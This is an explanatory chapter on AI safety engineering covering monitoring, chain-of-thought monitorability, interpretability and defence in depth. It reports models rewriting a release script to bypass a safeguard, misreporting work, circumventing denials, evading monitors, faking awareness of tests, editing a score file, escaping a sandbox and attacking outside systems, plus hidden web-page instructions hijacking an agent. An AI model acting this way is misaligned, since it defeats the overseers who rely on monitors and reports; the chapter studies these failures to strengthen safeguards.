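Antifragility is a slower kind of feedback, in which the system learns from its failures. Hendrycks is wary of models that keep learning while in use, and cites the chatbot Tay as a cautionary example.

Tay lacked most of the parts of a good feedback loop. It learned from material the public supplied, so anyone who wanted it to post offensive remarks could keep supplying more. No limit stopped it from learning when its output got worse, and the only effective correction was to take it offline.

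*Position* (2025), a paper that argues for antifragility in AI safety, criticises developers' usual practice of patching each weakness after an attack. It proposes controlled exposure to rare events, continuous monitoring for new kinds of attack, and safe stress tests while a system is in use. It disagrees with Hendrycks less than it first appears to, because Tay's exposure was uncontrolled. A developer can instead expose an isolated copy of the model to attacks, inspect what it has learned and decide whether to release the new version.

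Continuous learning also makes tests go out of date. If a model changes every day, Monday's test results don't apply to Friday's model, and the last good version may be hard to identify. GPT-4o also learned from its users, but in separate updates, so OpenAI had a previous version to restore.

An organisation avoids these problems when its staff do the learning. They investigate a failure, write a test that reproduces it, change the model or its surroundings, and run the test again before release. OpenAI did this with its long-running model and found that better results on tests built from real failures led to safer behaviour in use. After the Hugging Face incident, it built another test to see whether a model given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

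A score of zero on such a test is an encouraging sign about a known failure but weaker evidence about new ones. Learning this way is also slow, and people can disrupt the feedback loop. At Anthropic, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

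## Making the system understandable to those who run it: transparency

An operator can override a system in time only if they know what it is doing. In engineering, transparency means that the people who run a system know enough to use it, override it and predict what it will do next. In Hendrycks's example, a pilot has to understand the autopilot partly to avoid engaging or overriding it by accident. The pilot needs to know which altitude the autopilot will hold and what will make it disengage, but doesn't need a wiring diagram.

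### Three things called transparency

In AI, people use the word for three different things:

- Documentation: what a developer tells users and regulators about a model's training, tests and known faults.
- Predictability: knowledge of how the model will behave in a given situation.
- Internal visibility: sight of the computation that produces the behaviour.

A system can have any of these without the others. Someone who has worked with a model for a year may predict it well without seeing inside it. A researcher may record every number inside a model and still have no idea what it will write next. Hendrycks defines transparency by what operators know, but the research he recommends for AI aims to make the inside of the system visible. That research may eventually help operators, but during a shift they need to be able to predict what the system will do.

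Documentation is the easiest of the three to supply. Developers of the largest models publish "system cards", which describe a model's tests and known faults. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on 3 September and revised it on three dates that month. One revision corrected health scores that a faulty test set-up had distorted. Another added a warning that a test without failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Anyone who read the card only on launch day missed both, so an assessor should ask who in the organisation reads the updates.

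### What the operator has to know

To judge whether a system is transparent enough for its operator, an assessor can take three steps:

1. List the decisions the operator has to make.
2. For each decision, write down what the operator needs to know to make it well.
3. Check whether the system shows this in a usable form before the decision is due.

The table applies the procedure to a person who supervises a coding agent.

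| Decision | What the supervisor needs to know | What the system should show, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a command | What it will change and whether anyone can undo it | A list of affected files, accounts and machines from ordinary code, before the command runs |
| Let the agent use a key | Whose key it is and what it opens | The owner and the permissions, before the first use |
| Interrupt the work | Whether the agent has strayed from its task | Each new kind of action, such as a first connection to an outside server, as it happens |
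| Accept the result | Which tests ran and what they found | The test program's own record, next to the agent's summary |
| Undo the work | Everything that has changed since the last good version | A complete list of changes that the agent can't edit, at any time |

Little in the last column relies on the agent's own account, because agents sometimes misreport their work. OpenAI gave its models coding tasks chosen to tempt them into dishonesty, such as claiming to have run a check they hadn't run. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, misreporting its work a quarter as often, but it still did so.

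A case from the same system card shows why timing matters. To forecast how Astra would behave, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. In one, the user wanted emergency changes released from an unreviewed copy of the code. A safeguard allowed releases only from the main copy. Astra rewrote the release script to make an exception, then tried to use it.

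The supervisor needs a warning before the agent edits the release script, so that they can decide whether the emergency justifies overriding the safeguard. A log that lists "edited release script" among 400 other actions does record the edit, but someone with ten minutes to read the log has only a second and a half for each line and could easily miss the edit.

An assessor can also test the supervisor's knowledge directly by pausing the agent at random moments and asking the supervisor what the agent is doing, what it will probably do next and how to stop it. If the supervisor often gets this wrong, the system isn't transparent enough, however much information is on the screen.

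### No design document to consult

An autopilot's manual is a good guide to its behavior because it describes rules that engineers had already chosen. Nobody chose the rules that a learned model follows. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and trains them on examples of that behavior, but a model can still depart from the Spec.

OpenAI measured one such gap between intended and actual behavior by placing models in simulated offices just after they had met a barrier, such as an "access denied" message, which it wanted them to respect. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. An operator who assumed that Astra would behave as OpenAI intended would therefore have been wrong about one time in five. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and the tests left out the safeguards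 that would normally surround the model.

Operators therefore depend on tests, which cover only some of the situations a model will meet. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, a problem called evaluation awareness. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of cases in which a model showed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Other models may not show an increase of the same size. The measure also missed any cases in which the model recognised a test without saying so.

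A simple calculation shows how much this can distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate r when it takes a situation for real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the test cases, the test measures

(1 − a) × r

If r is 10% and a is 50%, the test result is 5%, while people using the model for real work see close to 10%.

Apollo found that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. Because of this, and because Apollo had only three days, it thinks the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

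More realistic tests reduce the problem. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra voiced such awareness in only 9.6% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI removed every case in which either model had voiced it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. This is reassuring, although removing those cases can't account for suspicions that the models didn't write down.

Evaluation awareness can also make bad behaviour in tests less informative. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in simulated hacking exercises, where it attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions clearly ruled out internet access, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how far this affected its actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly takes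 to be fake, the results are weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. But the Claude models that broke into real systems, described under least privilege, show that it is risky to rely on a model to tell real targets from fake ones.

### The chain of thought

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, is currently the main way developers can see why a model does something. Because it is in ordinary language, a person or a monitoring model can read it without special tools. It is most useful when a model's actions alone are ambiguous. For example, if a model does badly on a safety test, its answers may not show whether it lacked the ability or failed on purpose.

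Operators may not always be able to monitor a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought. A 2025 position paper co-written by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and others called the chain of thought valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. A chain of thought need not include everything that influences the model's actions.

#### Measuring how much it reveals

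OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it has cheated. The score that OpenAI uses multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it correctly leaves alone. In the terms used for other safeguards, this is

score = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false alarm rate)

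A monitor that misses 20% of cheating and wrongly flags 10% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

The early measurements were encouraging. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale used then didn't seem to reduce monitorability much. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more computing power to do this, which OpenAI calls the "monitorability tax". A designer could reasonably accept the extra computation for an agent with access to production systems.

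In March 2026, OpenAI gave another reason for optimism in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A model that can't control its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it from a monitor either.

#### What changed with Astra

Six months later, Astra could control the form of its reasoning much better. OpenAI gave models a question and an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning during training.

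Astra's chain of thought was also less informative when nobody had asked it to change anything. Most of the decline came from shorter, sometimes empty, reasoning, and the gap to GPT-5.6 Sol narrowed but did not close when OpenAI compared chains of similar length. In one set of health questions, testers checked whether a monitor could tell that a patient's opinion had influenced the answer. Astra's reasoning tended to justify the answer on grounds that seemed independent of the opinion, although its final answers acknowledged the influence more often than its predecessor's did.

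When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors, though OpenAI found no evidence that it could hide reasoning it needed for a task.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because its alignment tests showed that Astra respects restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The replayed coding tasks are weaker evidence of this than they look, because the monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought. A model that wrote less incriminating reasoning would be flagged less often even if it behaved no better. Tests that count actions avoid this problem. In one, after a second model had just refused an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, while Astra never did. This test is also better evidence because OpenAI built it after Astra's training ended.

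The decline matters most for anyone who wants to rest a formal safety argument on the chain of thought. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, sets two conditions for such an argument:

1. The model has no dangerous capabilities when it works without written reasoning.
2. A monitor can detect any dangerous capability that does require written reasoning.

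Astra makes the first condition harder to meet because it can do far more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. AISI's results suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. Assessors should therefore ask for test results with written reasoning switched off, even if the product never runs that way.

Later models may reveal even less. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about "looped" designs, which pass the model's internal state through the same layers several times, allowing more computation before the model writes anything. The experts Fortune quotes worry less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants an industry-wide standard for monitorability.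 According to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, the chain of thought will very likely stop serving its present purpose within a year. OpenAI has promised not to accept a decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but the promise doesn't state the limit.

#### Why graders shouldn't read the reasoning

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI uses other models as graders and tries to hide the chain of thought from them. Suppose a model writes, "I can't fix this bug, so I'll make the test pass anyway." A grader that reads this will lower the score, and training will make such sentences rarer. But the model may still cheat, as can happen with other detectors used in training, and its chain of thought would then reveal less about what it is doing.

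The rule is easy to break by accident. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of the training of recent models, but it found no sign that this had damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees. A designer who trains or fine-tunes a model can check for the same mistake by inspecting the exact text each grader receives.

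### Reading the model's internal activity

If a model stops writing down its reasoning, the remaining option is to read the numbers inside it. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. Researchers can record all of these numbers, but working out what they mean is hard.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method called the Jacobian lens, which translates such a state into words:

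1. Take the model's state h at some layer and calculate how a tiny change in it would alter the model's final state, at the current position in the text and at later ones.
2. Average the result over many positions in 1,000 texts. This gives a table of numbers, J, for that layer. The averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one text.
3. To read a new state, multiply it by J, then by W, the table the model itself uses to turn its final state into a score for each word. Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores are W × J × h.
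4. List the words with the highest scores. These are the words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later.

For example, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens's reading included the word "spider", which was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. This shows that the model was using the pattern, and that the lens hadn't merely found a word associated with the question.

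The method has revealed some things that a model's output didn't. During an audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. As it wrote the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". Researchers had trained another model to please biased graders and hide this aim. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in that model even on unrelated questions, but showed neither word in a comparison model without the hidden aim.

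Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to test how much a model's good behaviour depends on its awareness of being tested. In a fictional scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that the executive planning to shut it down that day was having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers suppressed its internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). It still refused in the other 167, often on ethical grounds, so awareness of the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour. The original score of zero made the model look safer than it was, although the 7% isn't an estimate of how often it would attempt blackmail in real use, because suppressing the patterns puts it in an unnatural condition.

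The lens has limits. It shows only single words, so it may miss an idea that has no one-word name. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and some lists make no sense. More seriously, practised behaviour can bypass the patterns it reads. Anthropic found that these patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and that without them Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts but could hardly reason in several steps. A harmful habit that training had made automatic might therefore not show up in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring.

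The experiments with planted aims were also easier than a real audit, because the researchers knew which words to look for. Still, a reading takes little compute, so the lens could flag sessions for closer review. Anthropic has released the code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Outsiders can therefore check the method, but checking the findings about Claude requires access to its parameters.

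### When another model writes the explanation

Few people have time to read thousands of chains of thought or lists of words, so developers use other models to read them. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor Astra in its monitorability tests and GPT-5.4 to look for signs that Astra was reasoning about how it would be graded. An explanation written by a model is easy to read, but the operator may learn nothing new from it.

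Suppose an agent deletes a test and writes in its chain of thought that the test is a duplicate. A second model summarises this as "removed a redundant test". The operator now has two accounts of the deletion, but both rest on the agent's own statement. The second model would add new evidence if it compared the deleted test with those that remain. An assessor therefore needs to know what the explaining model examined besides the agent's own writing.

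Even then, models trained on similar text may share mistakes, as the panels of judges did. METR had a related problem when GPT-5.6 Sol adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was investigating. Other methods have a model describe another's internal state in free text. These descriptions can express ideas that the Jacobian lens can't, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that they may include details with no basis in the state.

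The spider experiment suggests how to check such explanations. If a model acted for the reason given, changing that reason should change the action. An operator can often test this without access to the model's internals. For example, if a reviewing model explains that an agent refused a payment because the supplier was new, the operator can rerun the case in a test environment with an established supplier. If the agent still refuses, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. These tests take time, so they suit serious incidents or a sample of routine cases better than every alarm.

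### Should the safeguards be public?

Developers train language models on large amounts of public text, which can include papers about the tests and monitors that will later apply to those models. Transparency towards the people trying to control a model can therefore also inform the model, whereas an aircraft can't learn from its own manual.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design favours publishing a system's design and keeping only keys and passwords secret. Openness lets outsiders find mistakes. For example, Redwood's reviewer could assess OpenAI's accidental grading only because OpenAI had disclosed it. OpenAI has also released data and code from its monitorability tests so that other developers can test their own models the same way, although some of the tests rely on private or restricted data. Secrecy also has a poor record against determined attackers, who may learn about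 a safeguard by probing it.

The case for secrecy is that some safeguards for models, unlike locks, lose value when the model knows about them. Like an exam, a test of a model becomes a poor measure once it is published. There is also some evidence that what a model reads can change more than its knowledge. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that researchers had trained on artificial documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks. Before the model had practised any cheating, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" when the model began to answer ordinary coding requests. Those researchers had deliberately concentrated the documents, so a few papers among billions of web pages would probably have a much smaller effect, though it may not be zero.

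A developer could remove descriptions of its safeguards from the training data, much as O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology. But an agent with a search tool could still find them, and a model that knows nothing about safeguards would be less useful to the people who build them.

For most systems, it makes sense to publish how the safeguards work and keep particular test cases secret, as one would a key. Similarly, when OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to harmful requests, half of the test prompts came from an attacking model whose prompts OpenAI had never used in training. The secret cases have to be replaced as they leak, and an outside evaluator should be able to see them. Otherwise, the developer could use secrecy to hide a weak test.

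The less a safeguard depends on secrecy, the stronger it tends to be. A spending limit written in ordinary code works just as well if the model has read the code. A monitor that works only while the model doesn't know what the monitor is looking for may fail after one leaked document, so designers shouldn't rely on it alone to prevent serious harm.

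## Stacking safeguards and judging the whole: defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several different safeguards, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends it for AI and quotes the American nuclear regulator's rule that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". The rule is sensible, but designers can't use it to work out how much protection a particular set of layers provides.

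### Three layers that each stop nine-tenths

Hendrycks uses a common picture from safety engineering, in which each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese and its holes are the cases it misses. An accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. His example has three layers:

1. Adversarial fine-tuning, which is extra training to refuse harmful requests, stops 90% of them.
2. An artificial conscience makes the AI less likely to harm people in pursuit of its objective, but fails 10% of the time.
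3. AI watchdogs monitor the AI in use and catch nine out of ten cases of bad behaviour.

He measures the result in "nines of reliability". If r is the probability that the system works correctly, the number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − r)

so 90% reliability is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine makes failures ten times rarer. The measure ignores how bad a failure is, so a chess program and a driverless car can have the same number of nines.

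If the three layers fail independently, one in 1,000 harmful cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all of them, so together they stop 99.9%, or three nines.

Now suppose that 2% of harmful cases have some feature that defeats all three layers, such as an unusual way of phrasing things that was missing from all their training data. Each layer still misses 10% of cases overall, so someone who tests the layers one at a time sees no difference. On the other 98% of cases, each layer must have a miss rate m such that

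0.02 + 0.98 × m = 0.1

which makes m about 8.2%. If the layers fail independently on those cases, the share that gets past all three is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1%. That is some twenty times worse than one in 1,000, and the system has 1.7 nines instead of three.

A small overlap is enough to cause this. The errors of any two of these layers would have a correlation of only about 0.18, less than half the average that Kohli measured among nine judges. The 2% figure also holds only if nobody is looking for the weakness. An attacker who finds the feature can use it to get past all three layers every time.

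### Why a weaker layer can be worth more

The table shows the effect of adding to these three layers or removing one. A layer "of the same kind" shares the others' weakness, while a layer "of another kind" has misses that are independent of theirs.

| Arrangement | Harmful cases that get through |
|---|---|
| Two of the three layers | 2.65% |
| All three layers | 2.05% |
| A fourth layer of the same kind, which misses 10% | 2.00% |
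| A fourth layer of another kind, which misses 50% | 1.03% |
| A fourth layer of another kind, which misses 10% | 0.21% |

The third layer stops less than a quarter of what gets past the first two, whereas by Hendrycks's rule of thumb it would stop nine-tenths. Adding more similar layers cannot bring the share of cases that gets past every layer below 2%. A different kind of layer that misses half of all cases looks weak when tested alone, but adding it halves that share.

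A spending cap in ordinary code is an example. It misses every harm that costs no money, but no unusual phrasing can get a payment over the limit past it. Layers can also differ in when they act. Hendrycks distinguishes preventative measures, which make an accident less likely, from protective ones, which reduce the damage. The *Titanic* had watertight compartments to keep it afloat but too few lifeboats for everyone on board. For an AI agent that manages a database, a backup that the agent can't reach is a protective measure, like the lifeboats. It can restore deleted records no matter why the earlier layers failed, but it can't make leaked records secret again.

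A designer also has to check that each layer applies to the harm in question. If a user makes an innocent request and the AI chooses a harmful way to carry it out, refusal training doesn't help because there is no harmful request to refuse. Only two of Hendrycks's layers remain, and one case in 100 gets through even if they fail independently. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* covers five practices that AI developers use: filtering the training data, further training, monitoring, access control and evaluations before release. An evaluation can lead a developer to delay a release or add a safeguard, but it doesn't block anything once the model is in use, so it shouldn't count as a fifth layer in this calculation.

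### Which alignment techniques might fail together

Most developers rely partly on training to make the model itself behave well, and they have several techniques to choose from. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether combining these techniques would give real defence in depth. They compared seven:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
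- AI feedback: another model does the rating, using principles that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong training: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model does better than its supervisor.
- Debate: two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
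- Iterated amplification: a person divides a hard task into parts that weaker models can do, and training then teaches a stronger model to do the whole task.
- Scientist AI: the predictor without goals that Bengio and colleagues proposed.

Dung and Mai then chose seven conditions that might defeat a technique. For each technique and condition, they used published research and their own reasoning to judge whether the technique had a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. Two techniques overlap if the same conditions defeat both.

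| Condition | Techniques that Dung and Mai expect to cope with it |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Representation engineering, iterated amplification |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Debate, Scientist AI |
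| AI systems collude with one another | Human feedback, representation engineering |
| Training on one narrow bad habit makes a model misbehave widely | Representation engineering, iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
| Judging an answer is hardly easier than producing it | Representation engineering, iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | Scientist AI |

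The first three techniques are the cheapest and fit most easily into current training. They also fail under almost the same conditions. The only difference is collusion, which can't affect human feedback because no second model does the rating. A developer who uses all three therefore gets much less protection than three techniques that fail independently would provide.

Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only the last condition clearly causes both to fail. But Dung and Mai know of no leading model that uses debate, and debate may not fit into the usual training process. The arithmetic above supports their recommendation that research favour techniques that fail differently from the rest, even if those techniques fail more often.

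Their method is limited because they ran no experiments and assigned no probabilities, and because two techniques can share a weakness without failing on the same cases. Some of the verdicts are also debatable. Dung and Mai conclude that iterated amplification avoids the weaknesses of the three cheap techniques, but elsewhere they warn that it may be prone to deception and may work poorly in new situations. They describe the analysis as exploratory and want experiments to test it.

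They also left out monitoring and other controls on a finished model. A company that buys a model can't choose or replace the techniques its developer used, so for that company they amount to one layer. The company can influence independence only through the layers it adds around the model.

### When another layer adds danger

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have accidents however well people manage them. These systems are complex, so nobody can predict all the ways their parts will interact, and tightly coupled, so a fault in one part quickly affects others. A safeguard is another part, so adding one can make a system more complex and more tightly coupled.

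Hendrycks accepts this caveat. People who avoid nearly all contact with others to escape a virus may weaken their immune systems, which are another layer of defence. He adds that operators may receive contradictory instructions from several monitoring systems and not know which to follow. Safeguards around an AI agent could also interfere with each other. Suppose a monitor blocks an agent from deleting thousands of temporary files. The disk fills up, the logging program can no longer write, and a second monitor that reads the logs has nothing to check, even though both monitors are working as intended.

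Extra layers can also add risk. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied nuclear security, warned in 2004 that guards may take less care when they know others are on duty. Each extra guard is also someone who might help a thief. A monitor that can read every session and holds powerful credentials creates a similar risk, because an intruder who takes it over gains its access.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes a fatal case of overreliance. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. In principle there were two layers of protection, because the driver was supposed to watch the road while the car steered. American investigators found that the car could not identify the crossing lorry, and that its design had allowed the driver to rely too much on the automation and pay no attention for long periods.

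A short calculation shows how a new layer can make a system worse. Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of harmful changes. The company adds a monitor that misses 40%, and the reviewer comes to trust it and now misses 90% of whatever it lets through. Together they miss

0.4 × 0.9 = 36%

which is more than the reviewer missed alone.

Defenders of layering can reply that a layer can be simple. A blocked network connection works without any information from the monitor, and an engineer can test it separately by trying to connect. Hendrycks himself counts reducing complexity as a safety measure and gives the example of electrical connectors that fit together in only one way. The designer can also settle contradictions between layers in advance by letting any layer stop an action and no layer overrule that stop. To limit overreliance, reviewers can record their own verdict before they see the monitor's,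 and the company can slip known bad changes into their work to check that they are still paying attention.

Testing each layer separately is useful, but it can't show how the layers affect one another. Dobbe, drawing on Leveson, argues that reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system. Designers therefore also have to test the whole stack, then repeat the test with each layer removed in turn. If removing a layer makes no difference, it may be adding only complexity, although it may still guard against a harm the test didn't cover.

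Engineers disagree about whether good management can prevent accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems. Optimists point to air traffic control and nuclear power plants, which have low accident rates. Hendrycks reports the objection that the operators of these systems understand the technology almost completely and have had decades of stable procedures to learn from. Developers have neither advantage with a language model they replace every few months, which is a further reason to keep the layers of safeguards around it simple.

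### How developers and lawmakers use the idea in 2026

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), developers typically use several safeguards as complementary layers. OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core principles in *How we think about safety and alignment*: "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy."

In OpenAI's September incident, a second layer of defence worked after the first failed. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* explains that a model in training exploited a mistake in the settings of DNS, the internet's address system, and reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its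 expanded monitoring. In the replay, an alert went out about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. The replay is weaker evidence than the September case, because OpenAI had expanded the monitoring after that attack and knew what had happened.

The monitoring has four stages, starting with the detectors of internal activity described under negative feedback, followed by reviewer models, investigating agents and finally a person. If the later stages see only what the detectors pass on, all four should count as one layer when multiplying miss rates, because the later stages can't catch anything the detectors missed.

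OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) organises the company's protections into four layers: alignment, sandboxing (running the model in a closed environment), safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. Once people are using the model, alignment and controls on the wider system become more important. OpenAI says it judges at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient.

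But the layers may become more alike. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If models configure the sandbox, run the monitor and investigate the alerts, a weakness they share could affect three of the four layers.

#### Safety cases

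In other industries, a company often has to justify its safeguards as a whole. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The National Academies note that this approach depends on the system operating in conditions similar to those its designers considered. A safety case for a training run is harder to write because the model changes during the run.

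OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that developers clean up training tasks that reward cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, store records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them, and monitor the run live. The guidelines don't cover the use of a finished model. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review the safety case and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges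 an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

One recommendation in IT之家's account is that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or grading other models. These records could help developers find where safeguards are not independent. If a faulty model graded the training of both an agent and its monitor, for example, both could have learned the same fault, and the developer would have reason to distrust them together. But neither account mentions a measurement of how often containment and monitoring miss the same cases, and a safety case that relies on both should include one.

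#### The International AI Safety Report and the EU AI Act

Dung and Mai quote the *International AI Safety Report 2025* as finding that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". The 2026 edition presents defence in depth as a way to compensate for weaknesses in individual safeguards. Because it is a review of research, it doesn't require developers to show that their layers are independent.

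The EU AI Act creates legal duties but requires little on this point. Article 15(4), which has not taken effect yet, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Redundancy is therefore optional, and the paragraph doesn't require evidence that a backup will survive whatever disabled the main system. A provider could install a second copy of the same model and call it redundant. An assessor who wants more than that has to ask what could make both copies fail.

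### A worked review of a coding agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its payment software and says it has four layers of protection. The agent's developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests. A smaller model from the same family monitors the agent's commands. The agent works in a sandbox, and an engineer approves every change before it goes live.

The reviewer starts with the harms, because a layer counts only if it can prevent the harm being considered. Here the agent could do serious harm in two ways, by writing a flaw into the payment software or by leaving the sandbox and copying customers' records. The sandbox doesn't prevent the flaw, since the agent is supposed to write code, and the theft involves no change for the engineer to approve. The company therefore has at most three layers against either harm.

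Next, the reviewer lists what the layers have in common.

| | Refusal training | Monitor | Sandbox | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The agent's own | Different, but from the same model family | None | None |
| Training data | The AI developer's | Mostly the same | None | None |
| Developer | The AI developer | The same AI developer | The company's platform team | None |
| Input | The request, the existing code and web pages | The same text, plus the agent's explanations | The agent's commands | The agent's summary and the monitor's verdict |
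| Credentials | The agent's service account | The same account can change its settings | The same account can change its rules | The same account can mark a change as approved |
| Staff | The AI developer's | The platform team | The platform team | An engineer from the platform team |

Reading along the rows reveals four common causes of failure.

The service account is the most serious problem. If a fault or an instruction hidden in a web page gets past the refusal training, the agent can use it to switch off the monitor, open the sandbox and approve its own change, so the three later layers depend on the agent not trying this.

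Three layers also rely on the same text. For example, a code comment might wrongly describe a security check as obsolete. If the comment misleads the agent into removing the check, it may also mislead the monitor, and the engineer then reads a summary that describes the removal as cleanup.

The agent and the monitor learned from much the same data, so the monitor may fail to recognise the kinds of flaw the agent tends to write.

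Finally, the same team set up the sandbox and the monitor, and one of its members approves the changes. If the team wrongly believes that the machines have no internet connection, nobody is likely to check, as nobody checked the machines in Anthropic's hacking tests.

The reviewer can now compare the available changes.

| Change | Common cause it addresses | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Give the monitor, the sandbox and the approval system separate accounts that the agent can't use | Credentials | Some engineering time |
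| Show the engineer the code changes and independent test results before the agent's summary | Text | Each review takes longer |
| Use another developer's model as the monitor | Training data, in part | The company's code goes to a second supplier, and the two models may still share many errors |
| Have someone outside the platform team attack the sandbox | Staff | A few days' work each time |
| Add a second monitor from the same family | None | More computing power and more false alarms |

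Separate accounts improve safety the most, because an agent using the shared account can defeat every later layer of protection against both harms. Ordinary code can enforce the separation. It is also easy to test by having an engineer log in as the agent and try to alter the monitor, the sandbox and an approval. All of these attempts should fail.

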